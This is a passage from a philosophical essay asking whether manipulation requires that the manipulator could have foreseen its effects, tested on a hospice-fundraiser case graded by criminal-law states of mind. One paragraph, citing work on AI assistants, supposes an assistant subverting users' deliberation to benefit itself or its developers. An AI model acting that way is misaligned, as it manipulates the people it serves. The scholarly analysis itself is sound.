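# Must a manipulator have been able to foresee the effects? The knowledge condition on manipulation and unequal knowledge

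## What manipulation is, and what a knowledge condition adds

Manipulation is influence on what a person believes, feels or chooses that is neither force nor honest persuasion. Everyday examples include guilt trips, emotional blackmail and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's. Philosophers seldom studied manipulation in its own right until recently, and they still disagree about how to define it. Some accounts include a knowledge condition, under which a person manipulates another only if they knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, what their influence would do. Other accounts don't require this knowledge and instead define manipulation by the kind of influence or by the influencer's attitude to the other person's reasons.

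### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, introduces the subject with two people who want money from a woman called Valerie. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over, which is coercion. Rick, who works for a charity, gives her the moral reasons he sees for helping people in need, which is rational persuasion. Neither man is manipulating her. If a third person got the money by convincing Valerie that her friends would scorn her for refusing, most people would call that manipulation, even though this person neither threatened her with force nor gave her any reason to think well of the cause.

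Coercion normally happens in the open. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) takes it to involve the threat or use of force and describes it as "transparent and blunt", though he would also call it coercion when an employer threatens to sack anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. Valerie still deliberates when Cody threatens her, but he has given her a reason that she will find irresistible. Rick also relies on her deliberation, but leaves her free to find his reasons weak. A manipulator takes a defective route, which means influencing someone (the target) by getting round, degrading or exploiting her reasoning instead of giving her reasons to assess.

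What makes a route defective is much harder to say. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each family misses cases. For instance, manipulation doesn't require secrecy, since the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what is going on and gives in anyway.

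Manipulation also can't be defined as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes to influence his companion without giving her reasons, but few people would accuse him of manipulating her. Todd suspects that this is partly because the man relies on no special knowledge of her situation or psychology. If so, whether someone manipulates may depend partly on what they know. Todd also offers an explanation that doesn't involve special knowledge, which is that people who agree to go on a date accept such tactics as part of it.

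### The influence and the state of mind

Many definitions of manipulation include both what happens to the target and the influencer's state of mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, describes manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". The word "deliberately" refers to the influencer's state of mind, and without it the definition would cover far more cases.

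Whether a false statement is a lie depends on this second part. On Sunstein's view, someone who says that climate change is not real, and believes it, may be reckless or negligent but is not lying. English has the word "falsehood" for the statement alone and "lie" for the statement together with a certain state of mind. It has no such pair for manipulation, so a person who complains of manipulation may be describing only what happened to their reasoning, or may also be making an accusation about what someone else had in mind.

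Theorists have proposed two main requirements on the influencer's state of mind, which are easy to confuse. The intention condition requires the manipulator to aim, consciously or not, at an effect on the target. The knowledge condition requires that the manipulator knew of the effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. For example, a doctor who delivers a grave diagnosis foresees distress without aiming at it, while a salesman may aim at a sale without knowing why his pitch works.

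The salesman example also shows that "effect" is ambiguous. It can mean the final outcome, such as a sale, or the change in the target's reasoning that leads to it. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) points out that an influencer can attend closely to the outcome and give no thought to how the means affect the target. The dispute over the knowledge condition is mostly about the effect on reasoning, since people who try to influence others usually know what outcome they want.

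### Five grades of state of mind

Knowledge comes in degrees, and criminal law already has a scale for them. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US states to adopt or adapt, recognises four culpable states of mind. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five US states with culpability provisions that show the code's influence.

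Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely with respect to a result when causing it is their "conscious object". They act knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. The code also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, for recklessness, or from the care a reasonable person would take, for negligence. Outside criminal law, failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed is usually enough for negligence.

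Blameless ignorance is the level below negligence. The person did not foresee the result, and no reasonable person in their position would have. The code has no special name for this, but it makes ignorance or mistake a defence whenever it rules out the state of mind that an offence requires. The code also allows for minor violations, and for some offences under other statutes, that require no culpable state of mind.

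The order of the grades reflects a moral judgement. The ALI Adviser reports that Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021) treated purpose and knowledge as deliberate choices made in full awareness of the harm, and recklessness and negligence as insufficient concern with a risk. One might instead draw the line between recklessness and negligence, because the reckless person, like the knowing one, has thought of the danger, and the negligent person has not.

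The code applies its grades separately to each element of an offence, whether conduct, surrounding circumstances or a result. So a person can act purposely towards one result and negligently towards another, as people trying to influence others very often do.

### One phone call at five grades

Suppose a fundraiser for a hospice charity telephones a past donor whose husband died three weeks ago. The fundraiser tells her a true story about a man who died in pain because the hospice could not afford a nurse, and whose wife has wondered ever since whether she could have done more. The donor's grief turns into guilt. She stops considering what she can afford or what the charity would do with the money, and she gives £2,000, far more than she would have given if she had been thinking clearly.

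The words, the clouding of her judgement and the gift are the same in every version of the case. The fundraiser always wants the gift. The versions differ only in what he knew, suspected or should have known about the clouding.

In the purposeful version, he has read the husband's obituary and picks this story to cloud the widow's judgement. He expects it to make her feel guilty, and he thinks guilty people don't calculate carefully.

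The knowing fundraiser has no such method. He has called dozens of newly bereaved people and is practically certain that the story will overwhelm this one. He tells it because it is next on his list, and he would be just as pleased if she gave after thinking it over calmly.

The reckless fundraiser only suspects that the donor is vulnerable. A colleague has written "recent loss?" in her file, and the fundraiser sees a real chance that the story will upset her too much for her to think straight. He is behind on his quota, so he tells it anyway.

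Suppose instead that he is almost sure that she is in mourning, and avoids opening the file so that he can say he never knew. This is wilful ignorance, which means avoiding information in order not to know something one suspects. It falls near the boundary between recklessness and knowledge. The *Model Penal Code* gives him little defence, because it treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of that fact, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

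The negligent fundraiser has a file in front of him that records the husband's death and its date. Any careful fundraiser would have read it, but he doesn't bother, and it never occurs to him that the donor might be grieving.

Finally, the fundraiser may be blamelessly ignorant. He has read the file, and the death isn't recorded there or anywhere else he could reasonably have checked. The charity has told the same story to thousands of people without trouble.

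This last fundraiser lacks a fact about the donor, but he could instead have lacked a piece of psychology. Suppose he knows that her husband has just died, but not that a story like this can disable a grieving person's judgement. In the code's terms, her bereavement is a circumstance and her clouded judgement is a result, and he can stand at a different grade towards each. Reading a file takes a minute, but learning how grief affects decisions may take training or long experience, so it is less obvious when a reasonable person ought to have known about the effect.

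### Where the line might fall

Views differ on which of the five phone calls are manipulation. If manipulation requires purpose, only the fundraiser who uses the clouding of the donor's reasoning as his method manipulates the donor. If knowledge is enough, the fundraiser who was practically certain of that effect does too. A more permissive view adds recklessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal of this kind, on which it is enough to aim to get one's way and be reckless about the means. The knowledge condition as defined above also covers negligence, because the negligent fundraiser could reasonably have foreseen what the story would do. It excludes only blameless ignorance. Someone who thinks that the influence alone makes manipulation will count all five calls, since the donor's reasoning suffers in the same way each time.

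Where the intention condition falls on this scale depends on which intention it requires. All five fundraisers intend to get a donation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish a general requirement, that manipulators be agents who can form intentions and act on them, from a specific requirement, that their intentions have a particular content. All five men meet the general requirement, but only the first meets the specific one if it requires an intention to cloud the donor's judgement.

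Ordinary reactions support both sides. Jongepier and Klenk discuss an apology that sounds odd to many people: "I didn't mean to; I didn't realize I was manipulating you". If manipulation could happen at any grade, this apology should sound unremarkable. But the donor has been through the same call in every version. If she later learned that the fundraiser had not read her file, she might well feel that this explained how he came to manipulate her, not that he hadn't done so.

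One can also reject the scale. Some theorists care whether the influencer was indifferent to the target's reasons, and a blamelessly ignorant fundraiser may be as indifferent as a purposeful one. Others think manipulation is a matter of degree, with no grade at which it ends. Someone might also argue that even the purposeful fundraiser does not manipulate, because a true story about a hospice is a fair appeal to anyone. This last objection concerns the influence itself and does not bear on the knowledge condition.

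### Manipulation, blame and wrong

Three questions about the phone call are easily confused: whether the fundraiser manipulated the donor, whether he is to blame, and whether she was wronged. Philosophers commonly separate the meaning of "manipulation" from its moral status, as *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) does in setting out what a theory of manipulation has to explain. But moral status covers both whether the influencer is to blame and whether the target was wronged, and one can be true without the other.

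A person can manipulate someone and deserve little or no blame. Small children sulk and wheedle to get what they want, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it counterintuitive to say that they cannot manipulate anyone, even if their age makes them less blameworthy. On many views, manipulation also need not wrong anyone. For example, a footballer who feints to send a defender the wrong way tricks him without giving him grounds for complaint. A person can also deserve blame without manipulating anyone. If the purposeful fundraiser had told his story but the donor had weighed the gift coolly, the fundraiser would still deserve blame for his failed attempt.

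In the remaining case, someone has been wronged, or at least has a legitimate claim, though no one is to blame and perhaps no one manipulated them. Someone who takes the wrong umbrella from a restaurant after checking it as carefully as anyone could is not a thief and has nothing to be ashamed of, but they still have to give it back. Likewise, the widow might have a claim against the charity for her £2,000 even if the fundraiser was not to blame for his ignorance, and she could press it without settling whether he manipulated her.

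The distinction between whether someone manipulated and whether they are to blame matters particularly for the knowledge condition, because an intuition that seems to support the condition may really be about blame. Both "he had no idea, so he didn't manipulate her" and "he had no idea, so don't blame him" sound right to many people, but it is possible to accept the second and reject the first. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that some philosophers deny that manipulation implies culpability. He adds that even if manipulation does imply some kind of guilty mind, that leaves open which kind.

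The grades borrowed from criminal law need the same care. In the *Model Penal Code*, a person's state of mind can determine both whether they committed an offence and how serious it was. Under a knowledge condition on manipulation, what a person knew helps determine whether they manipulated anyone at all. A critic of the condition can accept everything the scale implies about how much each fundraiser is to blame and still maintain that all five manipulated the widow.

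Unequal knowledge makes the question hard because what a person could reasonably have foreseen depends on what they already knew and could have found out. Under a knowledge condition, the same story might therefore be manipulation when a bereavement counsellor tells it and an innocent mistake when a student volunteer does. The donor hears the same words and loses the same money either way, and she usually can't tell how much the person on the phone understands.

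## Accounts that require the manipulator to intend or foresee the effect

Accounts that make manipulation depend on the manipulator's state of mind usually start with what the manipulator was trying to do. They also implicitly require some foresight, because nobody can try to cloud someone's judgement without a belief about what would cloud it. The accounts differ in how much foresight they require and in whether the manipulator's expectation must be reasonable. Few authors explicitly set a condition on what the manipulator could have foreseen, and such a condition gives different verdicts on ordinary cases.

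### Noggle: trying to lead someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from eight very different-looking cases. They include a swindler who poses as a police officer, an adult who sulks until a friend gives in, and the students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who supposedly got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Noggle proposes that in every case someone tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals that govern them. In Noggle's view, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Desires should match what a person thinks she has reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most.

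In one of his examples, a couple, Jack and Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may be about to lay people off. Jack brings this up so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. He tells her nothing false, but he is trying to make her give a lot of weight to an irrelevant fact in her decision.

People often disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so Noggle has to say whose ideals count. He chooses the influencer's ideals for the target. Manipulation therefore resembles lying. Someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Likewise, someone who tries to make another person fall short of what he thinks is ideal for them is manipulating even if he is wrong about the ideal.

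The definition doesn't mention foresight, but Noggle's remarks on applying it do. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith manipulated him, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks it is rational for Jones to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he thinks his own actions will affect Jones's anger. So the account requires Smith to have an expectation about the effect. That expectation can be unreasonable, and Smith need not be confident of succeeding, since people often attempt things they think will probably fail.

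For this reason, on Noggle's account, someone can be a manipulator even when no reasonable person would have foreseen any effect. A fundraiser who rings donors at full moon because he believes moonlight will stop them thinking clearly is trying to lead them astray. The account also implies that the knowing fundraiser does not manipulate the widow, because he foresees that he will overwhelm her but isn't trying to.

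Noggle also treats sincerity as a defence. He says that a racist who stirs up racial fears that he believes are warranted is not acting manipulatively, although he may be doing something worse. Noggle says the same of a sincere advertiser, whom Gillian Brock had put to him as a counterexample.

It is less clear whether Noggle's later theory keeps the intention condition. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Noggle describes the "Mistake Account" in his 2025 book as treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or emotion, or giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement. This description does not mention an aim. However, Werner reports that a 2020 version still included an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, and that Noggle presented that version as an extension of the 1996 account. The theory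 could drop the attempt, because people can induce mistakes in others without trying to.

### Baron: an aim plus recklessness

Marcia Baron (2014) asks what a manipulator's *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind, consists of. Her answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combines the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". The fault is too little concern for the target as an agent who makes her own decisions. On this view, a manipulator must aim to influence what the target does but need not aim to damage her reasoning.

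Baron adds that manipulators may be unaware of their own intention. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Someone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but that denial is awkward because many people would recognize her behavior as manipulative from their own families.

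*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on the risks of AI systems that produce language, mentions Baron's point alongside its own definition of manipulation, which requires no intent. Her point gives that definition limited support, because her account still requires an intention, even if the manipulator is unaware of having it.

How much foresight Baron requires depends on how strictly we read "recklessness". If it has its criminal-law sense, which includes awareness of the risk, the negligent fundraiser is not a manipulator. If it just means too little concern, he may well be one, and so might a blamelessly ignorant fundraiser who wouldn't have cared if he had known. Michael Klenk's indifference account develops this looser idea.

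### Definitions that require only an aim

Cohen regards it as more or less uncontroversial that manipulations aim at influencing people, but he doesn't require a more specific aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 book treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that instances resemble clear cases to varying degrees and no one feature is essential. The features include an intention to work the target as if she were a mechanism, exploitation of her vulnerabilities, and a lack of transparency. An influencer without that intention could therefore still manipulate someone if enough of the other features are present.

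Cass Sunstein's earlier working definition, which Cohen quotes, is that an effort to influence people's choices is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. The word "effort" implies an aim, but the rest of the definition describes the influence rather than the influencer's mind. In his 2025 book, Sunstein adopts a standard definition of deception as intentionally causing false beliefs. But he offers two separate accounts of manipulation and doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation, so requiring intention for deception does not by itself commit him to requiring it for manipulation.

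Other accounts require the manipulator to have a certain intention or knowledge about the means. Jason Hanna, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, suggests that manipulation involves the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation for the worse. The manipulator has to intend to use the means, but need not foresee that they will make the target's deliberation worse. Claudia Mills comes closer to a knowledge condition, because her manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and knows that they are bad. But someone could know this without any idea of how the reasons will affect the person who hears them.

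Some recent policy documents also require only an aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness or understanding. This does not imply a foreseeability condition, because all five hospice fundraisers have a goal, including the one who is blamelessly ignorant.

### Reasonable foreseeability

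Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) come closest to stating a foreseeability condition outright, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They describe subversion of a user's deliberation that "could reasonably be expected to lead to" outcomes favouring the AI, its designers or a third party. They present this as a particularly salient scenario, not a general definition, and allow that developers may intend the effect. They also think that depending emotionally on an assistant and deferring to it undermines a user's autonomy, even if neither the AI nor its developers intended to manipulate anyone.

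As worded, their phrase requires that subverting someone's deliberation could reasonably be expected to benefit the AI's side, but not that anyone could have expected the subversion. It would therefore cover even the blamelessly ignorant fundraiser in the hospice call, because clouding a donor's judgement with a sad story can reasonably be expected to favour the charity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related option for technology that learns to influence its users, which is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from becoming manipulative. This is very close to a foreseeability condition, since people can only take care against risks they are able to notice.

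A general version of the condition has two parts. A manipulates B by doing *x* only if:

1. *x* works on B by a defective route, and
2. a reasonable agent in A's position would have given this at least probability *t*.

The second part requires that *P*(*D* | *E*) ≥ *t*, where *D* is the claim that *x* works on B by a defective route and *E* is the evidence that a reasonable agent in A's position would have. The probability is the one a reasonable agent would assign, so A's own opinion or failure to think about the matter makes no difference. Because the condition is stated with "only if", someone can meet both parts without being a manipulator.

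This condition is weaker than the intention condition in most cases, because people who set out to cloud someone's judgement usually choose a method that they have good reason to think will work. But suppose a fundraiser picks a story in the hope of overwhelming a donor, and it succeeds even though a reasonable person would have put the chance at 2 per cent. If *t* is above 2 per cent, the formula implies that he did not manipulate her, although he aimed at this effect and brought it about. That seems wrong. The obvious repair is to require that the influencer either aimed at the defective route or could have foreseen it.

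### Four settings

The formula doesn't specify what A has to foresee, how probable it must be, on what evidence, or by whose standard. An example with invented figures can show how much depends on these choices. In it, the hospice story stops 95 in 100 newly bereaved donors from thinking clearly, and 1 in 500 other donors.

In the starting case, the fundraiser must be able to foresee the clouding of the donor's judgement, *t* is 25 per cent, the evidence includes whatever the fundraiser ought to have checked, and the standard is that of an ordinary careful fundraiser. The table shows who meets the condition in this case and what happens when only one setting changes.

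| Setting | Purposeful | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blamelessly ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| He need only foresee the gift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *t* rises to 50 per cent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Only evidence he has taken in counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The standard is a bereavement counsellor's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

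If an account requires the manipulator to foresee something, the most plausible candidate is the defective route by which his influence works. Requiring him to foresee only the changed choice excludes nobody who is trying to influence anyone, since every fundraiser expects his story to bring in money. Requiring him to foresee harm excludes too many people. If the widow is rich enough not to miss £2,000 and giving it will comfort her, even a man who chose the story to cloud her judgement foresees no harm on balance, so he wouldn't count as manipulating her. Nor would people who manipulate others for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who uses manipulative tactics to keep a woman from going back to an abusive partner. He may be justified, but it would be odd to say that he isn't manipulating her just because he expects her to benefit.

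**How probable it must be.** The reckless fundraiser has seen the note "recent loss?" in the file. If a reasonable person would take the note to mean an even chance that the donor is newly bereaved, the probability that the story will cloud her judgement is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.002, or about 48 per cent. The negligent fundraiser never looked at his file, which records the death, so a reasonable person in his place would put the probability at 95 per cent. With *t* at 50 per cent, the negligent fundraiser meets the condition, while the reckless one, who saw a serious risk and went ahead, does not. This reverses the usual ranking of their blame, because the formula measures the strength of the evidence, not the attitude of the person who has it. A lower threshold avoids this result, but any threshold will produce some case like it.

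It also matters whether the probability concerns one call or many. If the charity rings 5,000 donors who are not newly bereaved, the story will overwhelm about ten of them. The risk on each call is tiny and no caller can foresee which ten donors it will be, but the charity can be almost sure that the story will overwhelm some.

Whether a manipulator could have foreseen an effect depends on which evidence we count. If we count only the evidence he had, the negligent fundraiser could not have foreseen it, since he never read the file. If we count all the evidence that exists, even the blamelessly ignorant fundraiser could have foreseen it, because of a fact he had no way of finding. It is more sensible to count the evidence he ought to have gathered, but this brings a moral judgement into the condition. How much checking we can demand depends on how easy it is and on how bad it would be to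 cloud the donor's judgement, so we can't establish what he could have foreseen just by listing the facts available to him.

Whether the effect was foreseeable may depend on whose standard we apply. An ordinary fundraiser would hear nothing unusual in the donor's voice. A bereavement counsellor would have the same evidence but also the skill to interpret it, and might hear that the donor is in mourning and expect the story to overwhelm her.

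Standards of reasonableness also include values. If "reasonable" means whatever is normal among fundraisers, those who rely on guilt can be excused because their colleagues see nothing wrong with it. Noggle's sincere racist raises the same difficulty. He may predict accurately that his words will frighten people, and differ from everyone else only in thinking that they ought to be frightened. The condition can count him as a manipulator only if a reasonable agent would both predict the fear and recognise it as unwarranted.

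### Excluding accidents

Daniel sees a stranger on a train who looks like his former partner, and he starts to crave alcohol. He gets off a stop early and buys a bottle. Seeing the stranger changed what he did without giving him a reason to do it, so a definition based only on the influence might count the stranger as having manipulated him. The foreseeability condition explains why that would be wrong, because no reasonable passenger would have expected to have this effect.

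However, the intention condition explains the case just as well, since manipulation must at least aim at influence and the stranger wasn't trying to influence Daniel at all. A better test is a case in which she is selling raffle tickets in the carriage and wants Daniel to buy some, and he buys ten because the resemblance leaves him too shaken to refuse. It still seems wrong to say that she manipulated him, and a definition that requires only an aim at the outcome has trouble explaining why. The foreseeability condition gives the right answer, but so does Noggle's account, since she is not trying to lead Daniel astray. Accidents are therefore a reason to require more than an aim at the outcome, but not a reason to prefer foresight to an intention to lead someone astray.

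Now suppose Daniel has told the stranger about the resemblance and what it does to him. If she takes her usual seat opposite him the next morning, she can foresee his craving. This may be inconsiderate, but few people would call her manipulative unless she sat there so that he would drink.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define manipulation by AI, uses intent to separate chance effects from a systematic pattern of manipulation. The distinction is useful, but it isn't obvious that it depends on intent. If the hospice story overwhelms bereaved donors week after week, the effect is no longer a fluke, even if nobody at the charity wants it. Repetition makes the effect easier for people at the charity to foresee. In cases like this, foreseeability distinguishes accident from pattern better than intention does.

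### A rule that people can follow

Noggle argues that it makes little sense to prohibit manipulation if people can't tell when they are doing it. An influencer may not know what the other person considers ideal, or what is true or appropriate, but she knows what she herself thinks. If her own view is the test, she can always tell whether she is manipulating someone.

Foreseeability gives a weaker guarantee. While he is talking, the negligent fundraiser doesn't know he is about to cloud the widow's judgement. But he could have found out by reading the file, and he can follow the instruction "read the file before you ring", just as drivers follow similar rules.

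Werner doubts that Noggle's own test guides people as well as it is supposed to. Under the test, an influencer should go by ideals she endorses, but they have to be ideals *for the other person*, who may have quite different needs and commitments. If she imagines herself in the other's place but keeps her own values, she ignores who the other person is, and if she adopts all of the other's values, she is no longer using her own. Noggle's account doesn't specify where between these extremes she should stop.

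The foreseeability condition avoids some of this difficulty. The fundraiser doesn't have to work out a widow's ideal emotional state to see that she will stop thinking about what she can afford. But he still needs to know how large a risk is too large and how much checking is enough, and "what a reasonable person would do" gives little guidance to someone who is honestly unsure.

A foreseeability condition has a clear advantage for outsiders, who can examine the evidence that was available to the influencer and ask what a careful person would have concluded from it. Noggle concedes that on his account outsiders can seldom tell whether a stranger is manipulating, because they would have to know her beliefs and motives. He concludes that we should teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulation, and not rely much on blame or punishment. According to Werner, Noggle later suggested using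 the influencer's own ideals as the test in interpersonal ethics and objective criteria for questions of public policy. Foreseeability falls between these two tests, since it applies a common standard but only to evidence within the influencer's reach.

Even so, the argument from usable rules does not establish that a manipulator must have been able to foresee the effects. A cook who serves her guests death caps, mistaking them for field mushrooms, has poisoned the guests even if no reasonable cook could have told the difference. The rule against poisoning people is still usable, because cooks can follow it by checking their mushrooms. Similarly, people might sometimes manipulate others unknowingly, and the rule against manipulation might require them to take reasonable care not to. Foreseeability would then determine who had broken the rule and who deserved blame, but not who had manipulated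 someone.

### Foreseeing an effect without aiming at it

The knowing fundraiser is a difficult case for the intention condition. On Noggle's account he isn't a manipulator, because he would have been just as happy with a calm decision, and that seems too lenient. The foreseeability condition lets us count him as a manipulator. It also lets us count Manne's Joan as one without appealing to unconscious intentions. If a reasonable person would expect lavish gifts to make neglectful relatives feel guilty, it doesn't matter what Joan tells herself about the gifts.

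Foresight alone is far too broad a criterion for manipulation, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. A surgeon has to put one of these figures first, and if she knows the research, she can foresee that either choice will sway the patient in a way that has little to do with reasons. If foresight were enough to make her a manipulator, she could not inform any patient of the odds without manipulating them.

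The encyclopedia compares such cases to a crowded underground train. Jones is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to use the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. He can foresee both kinds of contact, but he uses only the push to get something.

Cohen has a gentler example, in which two people realise early in a date that they are not a match. They fill the time with abstract discussion, argue carelessly, and each goes home with a couple of new beliefs that rest on bad reasons. Either of them could have foreseen this. Cohen concludes that neither manipulated the other, because they were cooperating in a conversation where both implicitly accepted that some bad arguments would be a side effect.

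These cases suggest that foresight matters when the person also aims at a particular choice by the target. The knowing fundraiser wants the widow's money, expects her to give it because her judgement is clouded, and could have told her something else. The surgeon may not mind what her patient decides, and she has no neutral wording available. The couple on the date only want to get through the evening. A condition that requires both an aim at a particular choice and a foreseeable defect in how the influence works is quite close to Baron's account. The main difference is that it depends on what a reasonable person would have expected, not on whether the manipulator was aware of the risk, so it covers the negligent fundraiser on any reading.

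### Wilful ignorance

The wilfully ignorant fundraiser, who leaves the widow's file closed, doesn't count as a manipulator under an intention condition, since he isn't trying to cloud her judgement. He also doesn't count as one if manipulation requires actual knowledge, unless strong suspicion counts as knowledge. He easily meets the foreseeability condition, even without opening the file. If he is 90 per cent sure of the bereavement, his own evidence puts the risk of clouding her judgement at about 86 per cent.

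The file matters when his suspicion is faint. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in ten that she has lost someone, and he doesn't read the file because he would rather not find out. On the evidence he has, the risk is just under 10 per cent, below the 25 per cent threshold. If we counted only that evidence, he would have a good reason to keep his suspicion faint. Counting the evidence he ought to have gathered removes that reason, because reading the file for a minute would have raised the figure to 95 per cent.

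*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) counts plausible deniability as one of three components of manipulation, alongside an intention and an incentive to change someone's decision. If manipulators typically keep their actions deniable, a test based on what they intended will favour those who are best at doing so. It is easier for the fundraiser to deny that he meant to upset the widow than to deny that he had her file on his desk.

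A person can also hide the truth from himself, as in Werner's example of Egon, who sincerely believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves Egon. By that standard, he never leads anyone astray when he acts in his own interest, so Noggle's account implies that his selfish schemes are never manipulative, however he carries them out. Werner places Egon at the extreme end of a range that includes ordinary self-serving bias. He objects that under Noggle's account people look less manipulative the less they care about others, when one would expect the reverse. The foreseeability condition avoids this problem because it doesn't judge Egon by his own standard.

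The reasonable-person condition has more trouble when someone else has arranged the ignorance. Suppose a manager at the charity has all records of deaths removed from the donor files, officially for privacy, because she has noticed that callers raise more when they don't know which donors are bereaved. The callers then check everything they can and find nothing, so the condition excuses them. The manager knows what will happen, but she never speaks to a donor. For the condition to cover her, we have to count her instruction as the act that influenced the widow, and ask what a reasonable person in her position would have expected it to do.

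## Accounts without a knowledge condition, and the objections they raise

When the hospice manager removes deaths from the donor files, her callers can't foresee that their calls will cloud anyone's judgement, but the widows they ring still stop thinking clearly. Several philosophers define manipulation so that what the callers could have foreseen doesn't matter. Some look only at what the influence does to the target, others at why the influence occurs, and Michael Klenk at whether the influencer cared about giving the target reasons. They all still need to explain why the stranger who upset Daniel on the train wasn't manipulating him, which is easy to explain with a knowledge condition.

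### The influence alone

Anne Barnhill's *What Is Manipulation?* (2014) defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals that apply to them, in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest or probably aren't in the circumstances. These ideals are much like Noggle's. An earlier workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, required the influencer to act intentionally. The published definition mentions neither intention nor foresight, so it leaves open whether the influencer must act intentionally.

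The draft compares two people who use the smell of fresh cookies. A homeowner bakes them before an open house because she knows the smell will make buyers like the house more, and a bakery worker puts them by an open window because he knows the smell will bring passers-by in. Barnhill thinks that only the homeowner is manipulating anyone, since a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie. Both people know what the smell will do, so their knowledge can't be what separates the two cases. But the comparison doesn't show that someone can manipulate without such knowledge, because the homeowner has it.

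The definition also requires the influence to be direct, so a father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy to make her agreeable doesn't count as manipulating her. The clause about self-interest excludes an adviser who talks a president into a war by telling him it will get him re-elected, even though the adviser is encouraging a terrible kind of selfishness.

Barnhill also seems to have changed her mind about whose ideals matter. In the draft, Mike tells his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil, when his real concern is the cost. Barnhill was then using Noggle's standard, so Mike manipulates Janice only if he himself thinks her guilt is excessive. In the 2014 version, which Klenk quotes in an earlier paper, the trip is to New York, and Mike does think it is dangerous and that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. Barnhill still calls this manipulation,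 even though Mike foresees only that Janice will feel guilty, not that her guilt will be unwarranted. If she is right, a manipulator can be sincerely mistaken about what makes his influence defective.

If Barnhill's definition is taken as complete, it implies that the blamelessly ignorant fundraiser manipulates the widow, which many people would accept. It also implies that the stranger manipulates Daniel by resembling his former partner, which almost nobody would accept. The word "directly" in the definition doesn't clearly exclude the stranger, because seeing her affects Daniel's desires without a drug or anything else in between, and Barnhill concedes in the draft that the word is imprecise.

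Allen Wood (2014), in *Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation*, goes further and allows that an institution such as advertising can manipulate people without any manipulator. Klenk reports that Wood finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisements can manipulate us without deceiving us.

This view suits cases in which many small contributions together cause harm. One person writes an advertisement, another chooses the audience and a third buys the space. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen that thousands of such advertisements would leave people anxious about their bodies and ready to buy whatever promises to help. Still, it is natural to say that advertising manipulates these people. A defender of the knowledge condition could answer that "manipulate" is a figure of speech here, as when people say that the market punished a company. But those who complain about advertising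 usually want to hold somebody responsible, so the better reply seems to be that the industry as a whole had plenty of evidence about its effects, even if no individual did.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects to attempts to identify manipulation by looking only at the influence itself. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a fair conversation, so he thinks we need to know why the speaker said it. This is a good objection to software that scans text for manipulative phrases, but it is weaker against Barnhill, whose test concerns the effect on the listener. If the promise was real and the listener feels exactly as guilty as she should, Barnhill can say that nobody has manipulated her, whatever the speaker had in mind.

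### Why the influence occurs

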